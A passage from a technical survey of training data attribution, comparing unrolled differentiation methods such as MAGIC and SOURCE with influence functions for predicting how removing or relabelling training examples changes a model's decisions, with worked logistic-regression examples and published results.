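(1 − e^(−κτ)) / κ

and each later segment multiplies the result by its own e^(−κτ). The numerator is the fraction that determined the effects of labels A and B in least squares. If training continues long enough, the expression approaches 1/κ, as in an influence function.

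In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, a compressed form that is practical for large networks. In this setup, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same approximation.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing training data. Researchers remove many random subsets of the data, retrain after each removal, and compare each retrained model's output on a test input with the method's prediction. The score is the rank correlation between outputs and predictions, so 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in the right order and 0 is chance level. With checkpoints from a single run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, influence functions and TRAK, which approximates the network by a linear model around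 its final parameters.

One test of SOURCE used clothing photographs, with 30% of the examples relabelled, and stopped training after three passes through the data. SOURCE did better than both TracIn and influence functions. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, probably because they assume that training has converged. However, the wrong labels were already present in the recorded run, and the test measured the effect of removing examples, not of changing their labels.

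### MAGIC's backward pass

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom compute the exact derivative of a test output with respect to the weight of every training example. For plain gradient descent, this is the quantity that Hara and colleagues compute. But MAGIC differentiates whatever update rule the training program uses, including optimisers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients. The saved state of a step consists of the parameters and any such averages. The calculation has five parts:

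1. Compute Δ, the gradient of the test output with respect to the final state.
2. Load the state and the batch from the last step.
3. Use Δ to compute how the weight of each example in the batch affects the test output through this step, and add the result to that example's total.
4. Update Δ so that it measures the sensitivity of the output to the state before this step. For plain gradient descent, this means multiplying it by I − αH.
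5. Move back one step and repeat from part 2 until the start of the run.

The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order, which is difficult without saving them all. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which divides the run into k segments and saves only the first state of each. When the backward pass reaches a segment, REPLAY repeats the training from the saved state, dividing the segment further if it is still too long. Repeating a step must give exactly the same result, so the program has to fix the order of the data and all other random choices.

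For a training run of T steps, REPLAY stores about k log_k(T) states and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. With 1,024 steps, k = 32 requires roughly 64 stored states and three training runs, while k = 4 requires about 20 states and six runs.

Including the backward calculations, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model once. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, that took 15 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip and covered all 50,000 training images but only one test image. TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single test image, but their running time hardly grows with more test images, whereas MAGIC's grows in proportion.

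| Method | What it stores | Feedback between steps | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psi, last step | one step | none | one dot product per label |
| TracIn | some checkpoints | none | gradients at each checkpoint |
| SGD-influence | every step | at every step | one backward pass per test input |
| SOURCE | six checkpoints | averaged over three segments | curvature at each checkpoint |
| MAGIC | a small share of the states at a time | at every step, including the optimiser's averages | three to five training runs per test input |

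### How well MAGIC predicts removals

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data and retrained with all the random choices fixed. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. On this task MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss well, which matters when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in size that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

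The predictions get worse as more data are removed, up to the 20% that Ilyas and Engstrom tested, because a derivative describes only small changes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten training runs and 500 test images. The average LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, the average LDS was above 0.99 in both cases. How quickly the predictions get worse therefore depends heavily on the model and its training.

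Training from scratch is harder to predict. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic. MAGIC's scores for a full run of about 30,000 steps had an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.22, even after a correction for numerical overflow, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps. They also tested the dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint, which is close to the last-step approximation. Its LDS was near zero on short stretches where MAGIC's was between 0.57 and 0.99.

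All these tests removed examples at random. Gunn (2026) points out in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that random removals may not represent important uses, such as removing many closely related examples. The five cars are such a group, and their effects on the test car all go in the same direction, while the effects of randomly chosen examples partly cancel. Correcting the car labels can therefore move the score much further than a random change of the same size.

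### Many test inputs

With MAGIC, explaining 500 decisions takes as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the number of backward passes by combining test inputs. The backward pass is linear in its starting vector, so starting from a weighted sum of test gradients gives the same weighted sum of the test inputs' influence scores. The method runs a limited number of these passes and estimates each test input's scores as a mixture of the results. To find the right mixture, it also runs the recurrence forwards once for each backward pass.

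The paper introduces two ways of choosing the weighted sums. MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error of the influence scores. SPELL gives each test input equal importance, which should raise the LDS. The table shows SPELL's average LDS for 500 test inputs, with MAGIC's exact derivatives in the last row.

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Short stories, 1% removed |
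|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Combining test inputs to cut the number of backward passes to a fifth gives about half the LDS. That is better than running 100 of the 500 test inputs and estimating the others from them, which scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed. But it is a large loss of accuracy for anyone who needs to know whether a particular decision would change. A person who contests one decision needs only one backward pass, so combining test inputs doesn't help them.

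MAGE's results show why the choice of error measure matters. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error over all the influence scores was only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34. A few test inputs with very large scores can dominate the total error, so MAGE can get a low error by estimating those scores well and still rank the effects poorly for most other test inputs.

Gunn instead does the heavy computation before anyone has chosen a test input. It runs the recurrence forwards, which covers all test outputs for one data change, rather than backwards, which covers all data changes for one test output. The method does this for many random mixtures of data changes and saves the results. It also keeps higher-order terms, which describe how several changes interact. More computation can therefore reduce the error, which is not possible for a purely linear prediction once its derivative is exact.

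Computation and storage grow roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so an error ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as much of both. The guarantee also requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, which Gunn checked only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

### Moving weight from the old label to the new one

MAGIC can also estimate the effect of changed labels if the training pool includes a relabelled copy of each example with a weight of 0. The program places each copy in the same batches as the original. If the update divides by the batch size, the original and its copy must count as one example. The backward pass then computes a derivative for each, β_old for the original and β_new for the copy.

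Relabelling moves one unit of weight from the old copy to the new one, so the predicted change in the test output is β_new − β_old. For several flips, the program adds up these differences. The two-step car run gives the following changes in the test car's score:

| Change to one car | Predicted | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Add a copy labelled "vehicle" | −1.25 | −1.16 |
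| Relabel it as "vehicle" | −1.65 | −1.47 |

The prediction for removal is off by less than 1%, but the one for relabelling, which moves the parameters further, is 12% too large. MAGIC's high scores for removals may therefore not carry over to label flips.

In practice, the program does not need the extra copies. With the usual classification loss, an example with weight 1 − s on the old label t and s on the new label t′ has the same loss as a single example with the fractional label t + s(t′ − t), so the program can differentiate with respect to the label directly. This also works with more than two classes. For CIFAR-10, one backward pass could estimate the effect of changing any of the 50,000 labels to any of the nine other classes.

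The test output should be the score rather than the loss, because the sign of the score gives the decision. The score is also easier to predict. In experiments with clothing photographs, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* found that first-order estimates of a single step's effect on the loss gave worse rankings as the step grew. The rankings for the score stayed accurate because the score in logistic regression is linear in the parameters.

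This use of MAGIC follows from its definitions, but there seems to be no published test of it. Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC's predictions with retraining only when training data was removed, as did later work by Lee and colleagues and later work on sketching.

The closest experiment is in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, which flips training labels and retrains neural networks for more than 1,100 test cases from seven datasets. It chooses the labels by combining two rankings, neither of which follows the training run. One uses the label coefficients of a linear regression on the same data, and the other uses how similarly a training example and the test input activate the network's neurons. The program flips the highest-ranked label, retrains, and continues with the next label until the decision changes or it reaches a limit.

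This method changed more decisions than influence functions did and took less time. It finds labels worth changing but does not predict the new score, so it still requires retraining after every flip. The same test cases would be a good trial for MAGIC, which would need one backward pass per case to rank the labels and predict how many flips are necessary.

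## Influence functions for changed labels

An influence function estimates the effect of a label change by calculating how far the parameters with the lowest loss move. It does not follow the training run, but assumes that training has reached those parameters.

### From a zero gradient to the effect of a flip

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the total training loss, including any penalty. At the minimum, the gradients of all the terms add up to zero:

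Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂) = 0

Now move a share s of example i's weight from its old label t to the new label t′, and write ℓᵢ′ for the loss under the new label. The minimum moves to θ̂(s), where the gradient is again zero:

Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂(s)) + s [∇ℓᵢ′(θ̂(s)) − ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂(s))] = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to s, and then setting s to 0, gives

H dθ̂/ds + ∇ℓᵢ′(θ̂) − ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) = 0

and therefore

dθ̂/ds = H⁻¹ [∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) − ∇ℓᵢ′(θ̂)]

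This is the relabelling form of the influence function, the inverse Hessian times the difference between the loss gradients under the old and new labels. A full flip means s = 1, so the estimate extrapolates linearly from s = 0 to s = 1.

In logistic regression, the difference between the gradients is (t′ᵢ − tᵢ)xᵢ. The score of a test input x therefore changes by about

(t′ᵢ − tᵢ) x·H⁻¹xᵢ

Psi's corrected last-step formula is the same but has the step size α in place of H⁻¹. The effects of several flips again add up, so the decision still depends on a linear inequality in the labels.

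Suppose the training set consists of ten identical cars with a single feature equal to 1, and eight of them have the wrong label "animal". Training converges to p = 0.8, a score of 1.39, and the Hessian is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. The formula predicts that correcting one label lowers the score by 1/1.6 = 0.63, but retraining lowers it by 0.54.

*DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) derives the same expression for graph neural networks, which mix each node's features with those of its neighbours. Removing a node from the graph also changes its neighbours' features, so the formula for removal needs extra terms. Relabelling keeps the node in the graph, so these terms cancel.

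### The limit of a long training run

For squared error, the influence function is what unrolled differentiation produces if training goes on for ever. After T steps, the effect of a label on the parameters is α Σₛ (I − αH)ˢ xᵢ, with s running from 0 to T − 1. Multiplying the sum by αH makes all but two of its terms cancel, which leaves

α Σₛ (I − αH)ˢ = H⁻¹ [I − (I − αH)^T]

where ^T means the power T. If the loss curves upwards in every direction and the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, that power shrinks to zero and only H⁻¹ remains. In the earlier example with two training points, the effect of B's label was 2.44 after 50 steps. It would be 19.7 after 500 steps and 49.7 after 5,000, and the influence function gives 50 whatever the length of the run.

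Koh and Liang use the same series to avoid inverting the Hessian, which would take too long for a model with millions of parameters. They start with the gradient of the test output. At each step, they multiply the current vector by I − H, with H computed on one randomly chosen training example, and add the original gradient. This amounts to unrolling a hypothetical training run that stays at the final parameters. On handwritten digits, ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates, even though 50,000 draws cannot cover all 55,000 training examples. The resulting vector can be reused for every training example, so each test input needs only one such calculation.

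With other losses the Hessian changes during training, but the influence of the early steps fades. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves, under conditions that include smooth and bounded derivatives, that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function. With infinitely small steps, the estimated effect r of removing an example changes at the rate ∇ℓ − Hr. It settles where this rate is zero, at r = H⁻¹∇ℓ.

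An influence function therefore needs only the final parameters and the training data, not a recorded run, but it ignores how training reached those parameters. Bae and colleagues point out that it cannot reflect when an example appeared in training or which solution the optimiser tends to reach. If a model trains on one dataset and then on another, the formula treats the final parameters as optimal for both together. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that unrolled differentiation can capture the order of the batches. Unrolled differentiation also doesn't require convergence.

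The influence function can be very inaccurate when training has not converged, as in the 100-step run with five mislabelled cars. That run ended at a score of 6.24, where the Hessian is 0.0097. The influence function would predict that correcting one label lowers the score by 103, but retraining for 100 steps lowers it by 4.85. More training would make the prediction worse, because all five labels agree and the loss has no minimum.

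The Hessian must also have an inverse. Psi's film reviews have 11,132 more features than examples, so without a penalty the loss is flat in at least that many directions. A penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the parameters adds λ to the curvature in every direction, which makes the Hessian invertible but also makes the estimates depend on λ. In neural networks some curvatures can be negative, so Koh and Liang replace the loss near the final parameters with a convex quadratic. Even so, influence functions often fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining in deep networks.

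### Differentiating with respect to the label

As with MAGIC, it is also possible to differentiate with respect to the label itself:

dθ̂/dt = −H⁻¹ ∂(∇ℓ)/∂t

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) use this version in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*. For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, it gives H⁻¹x per unit of label change, the same as the relabelling form, because the loss is linear in t.

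With labels −1 and +1, they can differ greatly. In the earlier example with y = +1 and z = 4, flipping the label changes yσ(−yz), the factor in front of x in the gradient step, by −1. The derivative of this factor with respect to y is −0.053. Multiplying it by the label change of −2 gives a predicted change of +0.105, which has the wrong sign and is about ten times too small. Label values between −1 and +1 have no natural meaning here, so the slope at +1 is a poor guide to the value at −1. Moving weight between two copies of the example avoids this problem in either notation.

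Even with the right gradient difference, the derivative describes only a small change. In the ten-car example, moving a tenth of one car's training weight to the correct label lowers the score by 0.0614, while the formula gives 0.0625, which is 2% too large. For the full flip, the formula's estimate is 16% too large.

Adebayo and colleagues looked for labels that affect how well a model works for a particular demographic group. They replaced the gradient of the test output with the gradient of a group measure, such as calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. They flipped 10 to 30% of the training labels at random and checked the 50 examples with the highest influence. The share with wrong labels was 10 to 40% higher than with the methods they compared against. Ranking by training loss did poorly, perhaps because the models had memorised the wrong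 labels.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried an automatic correction on logistic regression with 20% wrong labels. They flipped the labels of the top 20% of examples in the ranking and trained for one more pass through the data. Calibration improved for all groups, and most for the smallest. This is good evidence for the ranking but little evidence about the predicted size of the effects, which they did not compare with retraining.

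### The fewest labels that reverse a decision

Yang and colleagues put the relabelling form to a harder test, because their method has to predict when a decision will change. For a given test input, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate how relabelling each training example would change the predicted probability.
2. Sort the examples, with the one that pushes the prediction hardest towards the other class first.
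3. Add up the estimated changes in that order until the probability crosses the threshold, and return the examples used so far.
4. If the sum never crosses the threshold, report failure.

The printed formula for the parameter change lacks a minus sign. This is probably only a misprint, since most of the sets reverse the decision.

Yang and colleagues trained logistic regressions with a penalty on loan records and four collections of text. For the texts, they used either word counts or numerical representations from BERT, a language model. They relabelled each set that the algorithm found, retrained the model, and checked the decision. Where the table has two figures, the first is for word counts and the second for BERT.

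| Dataset | Training examples | Set found | Decision reversed | Success when a set was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 21,120 | 61% | 49% | 80% |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 100%, 100% | 72%, 73% | 72%, 73% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 77%, 76% | 40%, 39% | 52%, 51% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 99%, 99% | 87%, 86% | 87%, 87% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 100%, 100% | 75%, 68% | 75%, 68% |

The abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can "always" flip a prediction is thus too strong. The sets are still small, averaging 0.3% of the training data for loans, 2.0% for film reviews and 0.5% for hate speech. Finding a set takes only 19 to 300 milliseconds per test input, so it is reasonable to try the method and check the result with a single retraining run.

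The estimate has two errors, which have opposite effects on the size of the sets. The ten-car example suggests that the formula overstates the effect of flips on the score, which makes the sets too small. But the algorithm adds up changes in probability, and the probability curve is nearly flat for confident predictions. At p = 0.98, the score has to fall by 3.9 to reach the threshold of 0.5. Following the tangent to the curve at that point instead gives a required fall of 24.5, over six times as much. This makes the sets too large, and it may be why the algorithm found none for 39% of the loan decisions. Adding up changes in the score would remove the second error.

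The labels in a set that reverses a decision are not necessarily wrong. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels and ran the algorithm on the resulting mistakes. On hate speech, an average of 56 of the 64 selected labels were wrong. On the loan data, an average of 12 of 35 were, hardly more than random selection would give. Someone who contests a decision therefore still has to check each label.

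The sets were more informative about a systematic error. Yang and colleagues gave 40% of the people in the loan data an arbitrary "tag X" and the rest "tag Y", then relabelled 90% of the creditworthy people with tag X as defaulters. For misclassified people with tag X, an average of 60% of the selected labels came from this group, compared with 23% for people with tag Y.

### A handwritten 0 that two labels turn into a 4

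Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. In a dataset with 1,404 training examples, changing the labels of two training images from 0 to 4 is enough to make a linear classifier label a test image of a handwritten 0 as a 4.

But Gupta and colleagues consider label changes "enough" if some linear classifier fits every training label after the changes and also gives the test input the desired class, and they count the fewest changes that meet this condition. They use this condition because they assume the attacker knows that the classifier is linear but doesn't know how it is trained. Many linear classifiers may fit the changed labels, and training may well produce one that still classifies the 0 correctly.

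They prove that finding this minimum is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in all cases, and they calculate bounds instead. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the desired label to the training data and train a classifier. The training labels that it gets wrong are the ones to change. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. On the digits, the average upper bound was 10.8 labels and the average lower bound was 0.03, so the true minimum is uncertain for most images.

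Gupta and colleagues then changed the labels in the upper-bound sets and retrained. They did the same with Yang and colleagues' algorithm. The table gives the average number of labels changed and how often the retrained classifier predicted the desired class.

| Dataset | Labels changed, Gupta | Success | Labels changed, Yang | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11 | 17% | 227 | 4% |
| Film reviews, word features | 1,758 | 99% | 67 | 61% |
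| Hate speech, word features | 1,072 | 61% | 373 | 58% |
| Tweets, word features | 4,256 | 100% | 216 | 54% |

On the digits, retraining produced the desired class only 17% of the time, so the two-label example is weak evidence that such small changes would alter a real classifier. Yang's algorithm did even worse, finding a set for only 8% of the test images. Most of these images are probably easy to classify, and adding up probabilities works worst when predictions are confident.

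Gupta and colleagues conclude that their tool produces the desired class more reliably, and it does on 12 of their 15 datasets. On the film reviews, however, it changed 26 times as many labels. Many of those changes have little to do with the test input, because the definition requires a perfect fit. If no line separates the two classes, the count includes all the label changes needed to make them separable.

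Across the 15 datasets, Yang's algorithm found sets for 8 to 100% of test inputs and succeeded for 4 to 61%. These rates are mostly lower than the original ones. A different training procedure may be part of the reason, since an influence function describes the minimum of one particular loss.

### Removing groups of examples

Reversing a decision usually takes many changes at once, and a first-order estimate becomes less accurate as the number of changes grows. The main studies of this problem cover only removing examples.

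In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues removed groups of 0.25 to 25% of the training data from logistic regressions on five datasets. They chose groups whose removal would change the model a lot, such as examples that shared a feature value or had a large influence on the same test input. Across 1,700 groups per dataset, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions were often far too small. An influence function can therefore identify which group matters most even when it can't predict whether removing that group would reverse a decision.

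The underestimate arises because removing examples also removes their curvature. Let g be the sum of the removed examples' loss gradients, and H_R their part of the Hessian. The two estimates of the parameter change are:

influence function: H⁻¹ g

Newton step: (H − H_R)⁻¹ g

The Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining data, which offers less resistance. For k identical copies of an example, it is the influence estimate divided by 1 − kh, where

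h = p(1 − p) x·H⁻¹x

is the example's leverage, its share of the curvature in its own direction. In the ten-car example h is 0.1, so the Newton step for removing four cars is 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 times the influence estimate.

Koh and colleagues found the Newton step much more accurate on four of the datasets, though somewhat less so on hospital records. They also showed that the high rank correlation is not guaranteed. If the correction factor is large for some groups and small for others, the influence function ranks them wrongly, and in constructed examples it gets the direction of the effect wrong.

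The Newton step needs a new inverse for every group, and its effects no longer add up. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, therefore correct each example separately and add the results:

Σᵢ H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

Without a penalty, and if the Hessian is invertible, the leverages of the n examples add up to the number of features d, so the average leverage is d/n. One of their datasets has 512 features and 1,600 sound recordings, which would make the average leverage 0.32 and the typical correction a factor of about 1.5. With the same number of features and 40,000 film reviews, the correction would be about 1%. A penalty makes both corrections smaller.

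When 0.1 to 5% of the training examples for image, text and sound classifiers were removed, the rescaled estimates were mostly close to the values from retraining, while the ordinary estimates were usually too small. On photographs of cats and dogs, the ordinary influence function also ranked groups of examples in the wrong order. Another test estimated the effect of removing a wrongly labelled copy of a test image that had been added to the training data. Rescaling again made the estimate much more accurate, which is useful for finding deliberately planted examples.

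In their later analysis of logistic regression with random features, Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate how far the influence function is from the Newton step. For k randomly chosen examples, the average gap grows like

(k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2}) / n²

apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the Newton step's own error grows like kd/n². The ratio of the two is √(k/d) + √(d/k). With 100 features and four removed examples it is about 5, so the Newton step has a clear advantage when the features far outnumber the removals. They also propose multiplying the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k), because removing k examples at random weakens the curvature in all directions. This brings its accuracy close to the Newton step's for random removals too.

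### Why these corrections do not help with relabelling

Koh and colleagues mention that influence functions overestimate the effect of adding examples. Relabelling removes one copy and adds another, and in logistic regression the two changes in curvature cancel exactly, because the Hessian at given parameters contains no labels. The Newton step for relabelling is therefore the same as the influence function. The ten-car example shows the difference:

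| Change | Influence | Rescaled | Newton step | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one "animal" car | −0.125 | −0.139 | −0.139 | −0.134 |
| Remove four | −0.500 | −0.556 | −0.833 | −0.693 |
| Relabel one as "vehicle" | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.539 |
| Relabel four | −2.500 | −2.500 | −2.500 | −1.792 |

The influence function understates the removals and overstates the relabellings. Applying the factor 1/(1 − h) to a relabelling would make the overestimate worse.

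For squared error, the cancellation makes the influence function exact for any number of label changes, provided the model has converged. It is inexact for removals because they change the Hessian. In logistic regression, the influence function's error for label changes comes entirely from the change in curvature as the parameters move away from θ̂.

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a standard bound for removals, under which the Newton step's error is at most a constant times the squared length of the predicted parameter change. The constant depends on how quickly the Hessian changes and how small its curvature can get. The proof works for any change to the gradient, so it also covers relabelling. But relabelling an example that the model fits with p = 0.98 changes the gradient fifty times as much as removing it, which makes the bound 2,500 times as large. If 90 of 100 identical inputs are labelled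 positive, the influence function predicts that flipping 20 labels will reverse the decision, but the retrained model's decision reverses only after 41 flips.

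## How the error grows as the parameters move

A model with one parameter shows why the influence function predicts 20 flips where 41 are needed. Suppose a logistic regression has only an intercept, θ, so all 100 training examples have the same score, θ. With 90 positive labels and 10 negative ones, training converges to p = 0.9, or a score of ln 9 = 2.20, where the Hessian is 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9.

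The influence function predicts that each flip from positive to negative lowers the score by 1/9, or about 0.11, so 20 flips would push it below zero. Retraining makes p equal to the share of positive labels, so the decision changes only when negative labels become the majority, after 41 flips. The last-step approximation instead underestimates the effect. With a final step of size 0.01, it predicts a drop of 0.01 per flip, so even flipping all 90 positive labels would leave the predicted decision unchanged.

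| Labels flipped | Last step only | Influence function | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 2.00 | −0.02 | 0.85 |
| 41 | 1.79 | −2.36 | −0.04 |
| 90 | 1.30 | −7.80 | no minimum |

The last-step approximation fails because it leaves out all the earlier steps, and the influence function fails because it uses the starting curvature of 9 throughout. The curvature is 100p(1 − p), which rises to 16 at p = 0.8 and 25 at p = 0.5. As it rises, the other examples counteract each flip more strongly, so near the threshold a flip lowers the score by only about 0.04. The curvature averages 18.2 between scores of 2.20 and 0, about twice its starting value, so reaching the threshold takes about twice as many flips as the influence function predicts.

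Unrolled differentiation has the same problem. Once the run has converged, differentiating through it step by step gives the same derivative, 1/9, which is already exact. Recomputing the curvature after some of the flips helps. Retraining after 10 flips and applying the influence function from there would give an estimate of 33 flips in total, and retraining after 20 would raise it to 38.

The influence function can also underestimate the change. If the labels start out evenly split, the curvature is 25, and the influence function predicts that flipping 40 negative labels to positive raises the score by 1.6. Retraining raises it by 2.20. In this model, the influence function understates the effect of flips that make the classifier more confident and overstates the effect of flips that make it less confident. Reversing a confident decision moves the score through zero, where the curvature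 is highest, so the influence function predicts the reversal after too few flips.

### What each step leaves out

The same error arises at every step of a longer run. The recurrence for the gap dₖ between the two runs uses Hₖdₖ as the change in the gradient. If L is the loss on the batch, this leaves out

qₖ = ∇L(θₖ + dₖ) − ∇L(θₖ) − Hₖdₖ

The length of this remainder is at most ½M‖dₖ‖², where M bounds how quickly the Hessian changes and ‖dₖ‖ is the length of the gap. Doubling the gap can therefore quadruple the remainder.

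Let εₖ be the true gap minus the predicted one. For logistic regression, subtracting the two recurrences gives

εₖ₊₁ = (I − αₖHₖ) εₖ − αₖqₖ

Each step adds a new error, and later steps carry it forward through the same feedback matrices that carry the effects of the labels.

The two-step car run shows the first part on its own, because only its second step has a remainder. The full recurrence was off by 0.18 for one flip, 0.81 for two and 1.68 for three, close to the ratio 1 : 4 : 9. In the intercept example, the errors build up and settle. With 10 flips, retraining lowers the score by 0.81. With a constant curvature of 9, that fall would change the gradient by 7.3, but the gradient changes by 10. Dividing the remainder of 2.7 by the curvature gives 0.30, the difference between the predicted and retrained scores.

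How much of an early error remains depends on the curvature of the loss in the direction of the error. In the intercept example, with steps of size 0.01, the feedback factor near the end of training is 0.91, so an error halves in about seven steps. Where the loss is flat, the factor is 1 and the errors add up. Where the curvature is negative, as it can be in a neural network, the factor is above 1 and later steps magnify the error.

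For neural networks, the error has another term, because the direct effect of a flip depends on the gradient of the score, ∇f, which the prediction takes from the recorded run. This term is roughly proportional to the number of flips times the gap, so it also grows with the square of the number of flips.

Relabelling an example can move the parameters about fifty times as far as removing it. If the remainder makes the prediction for removal 1% wrong, it would make the prediction for relabelling about 50% wrong, provided the square law still holds over that distance.

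### How fast two runs separate

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why influence functions often fail to predict the results of retraining neural networks. They examined five assumptions behind these estimates and found ways around four of them, including that the loss is convex and that TracIn can add up the effects of separate training steps. The fifth, which they saw as a real limit, is that the retrained parameters stay close enough to the recorded ones for a first-order estimate to work.

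To study it, they bounded the distance between two runs. Suppose the weights of some training examples change by an amount s, which alters the gradient by at most Cs at any step. Let τ be the sum of the step sizes and A the largest curvature, ignoring its sign. The final parameters then differ by at most

Cs τ (1 + e^(2Aτ))

The exponential comes from assuming the worst at every step, where the existing distance grows by a factor of 1 + αA.

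This bound can be far larger than the true distance because it treats curvature that pulls the runs together as if it pushed them apart. In the intercept example, one flip changes the gradient by 1 and the curvature is at most 25. For 100 steps of size 0.01, the bound is about 5 × 10²¹, while the true distance never exceeds 0.12.

Schioppa and colleagues also measured the distance between runs, since an upper bound cannot show that they do separate. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews and trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. From a saved checkpoint, they continued training twice with the same batches and random choices, but gave 16 examples extra weight in one of the two runs. The distance grew roughly exponentially with τ, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the fitted growth rates were between 30 and 130. At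 BERT's step size of 0.00001, such rates would double the distance every 500 to 2,300 steps.

The recurrence also produces exponential growth when some curvatures are negative, so exponential separation does not by itself make a linear prediction wrong. But if the distance grows like e^(λτ), the remainder can grow like e^(2λτ), and this error would eventually exceed the effect being predicted.

In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues measured how long predictions stayed useful. They reduced the weight of one training example by 0.01, continued training, and compared the changes in test loss with influence scores from the starting checkpoint. They used 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and repeated the experiment nine times. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and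 faded more slowly. Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions make useful predictions for only a limited number of further training steps.

That conclusion is probably too broad. The experiment used scores from TracIn and a Hessian-based influence function, neither of which accounts for the feedback through later training steps. Schioppa and colleagues derived a formula that does, but did not test its predictions in this experiment. The fading could therefore come from the missing feedback as well as from the remainder. MAGIC, which includes the feedback, later accurately predicted the effects of removing training examples over a whole training run on CIFAR-10.

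They also tried to correct wrong decisions by changing training labels. For each wrong decision, they took the 50 training examples that most supported it, gave them the label the test input should have had, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. On film reviews, this corrected far more decisions than relabelling random examples that shared the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average. These results support using the scores to choose which labels to change for a short correction, but they don't test the predicted size of the effect or what would have happened if the labels had been different from the start.

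Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, derived a less conservative bound. They wanted to find the training text behind personal information that a language model reveals, so they needed influence scores that remain meaningful after long training. They proved that an example's influence stays finite if the step sizes eventually stop increasing, the step size times the largest curvature eventually stays below 1, and the example's gradient keeps shrinking by at least a fixed factor from one use to the next.

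The proof has a gap because it assumes that the feedback matrices never magnify anything, which is true only without negative curvature. Schioppa and colleagues measured a curvature of about −5 in their ResNet, whose step size started at 0.1. The step size times the magnitude of the curvature is 0.5, which satisfies the condition, but the feedback factor is 1.5. Ten such steps would magnify an error by a factor of almost 58.

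Even if the gap were closed, the theorem would bound only the derivative. In the intercept example the derivative is only 1/9, yet the predicted number of flips needed is still half the number needed with retraining. The condition on shrinking gradients also doesn't suit relabelling, because in logistic regression a flip changes the gradient by the same amount however well the classifier fits the example.

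In an experiment on handwritten digits, Liu and Yang removed 100 examples from a logistic regression's training data, one at a time. The error in the estimated parameters grew roughly in proportion to the length of the removed example's gradient. This suggests that relabelling a well-fitted example, which gives it a long gradient, is among the harder changes to predict.

### The optimiser and the step size

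Deng and colleagues distinguished three possible causes of error in methods that follow the training run. The formula may not match the training program, for example because it assumes a different optimiser. Even if it matches, it may still use a first-order approximation. Rounding and small hardware differences can also change the result of retraining itself, though Deng and colleagues found this effect to be small.

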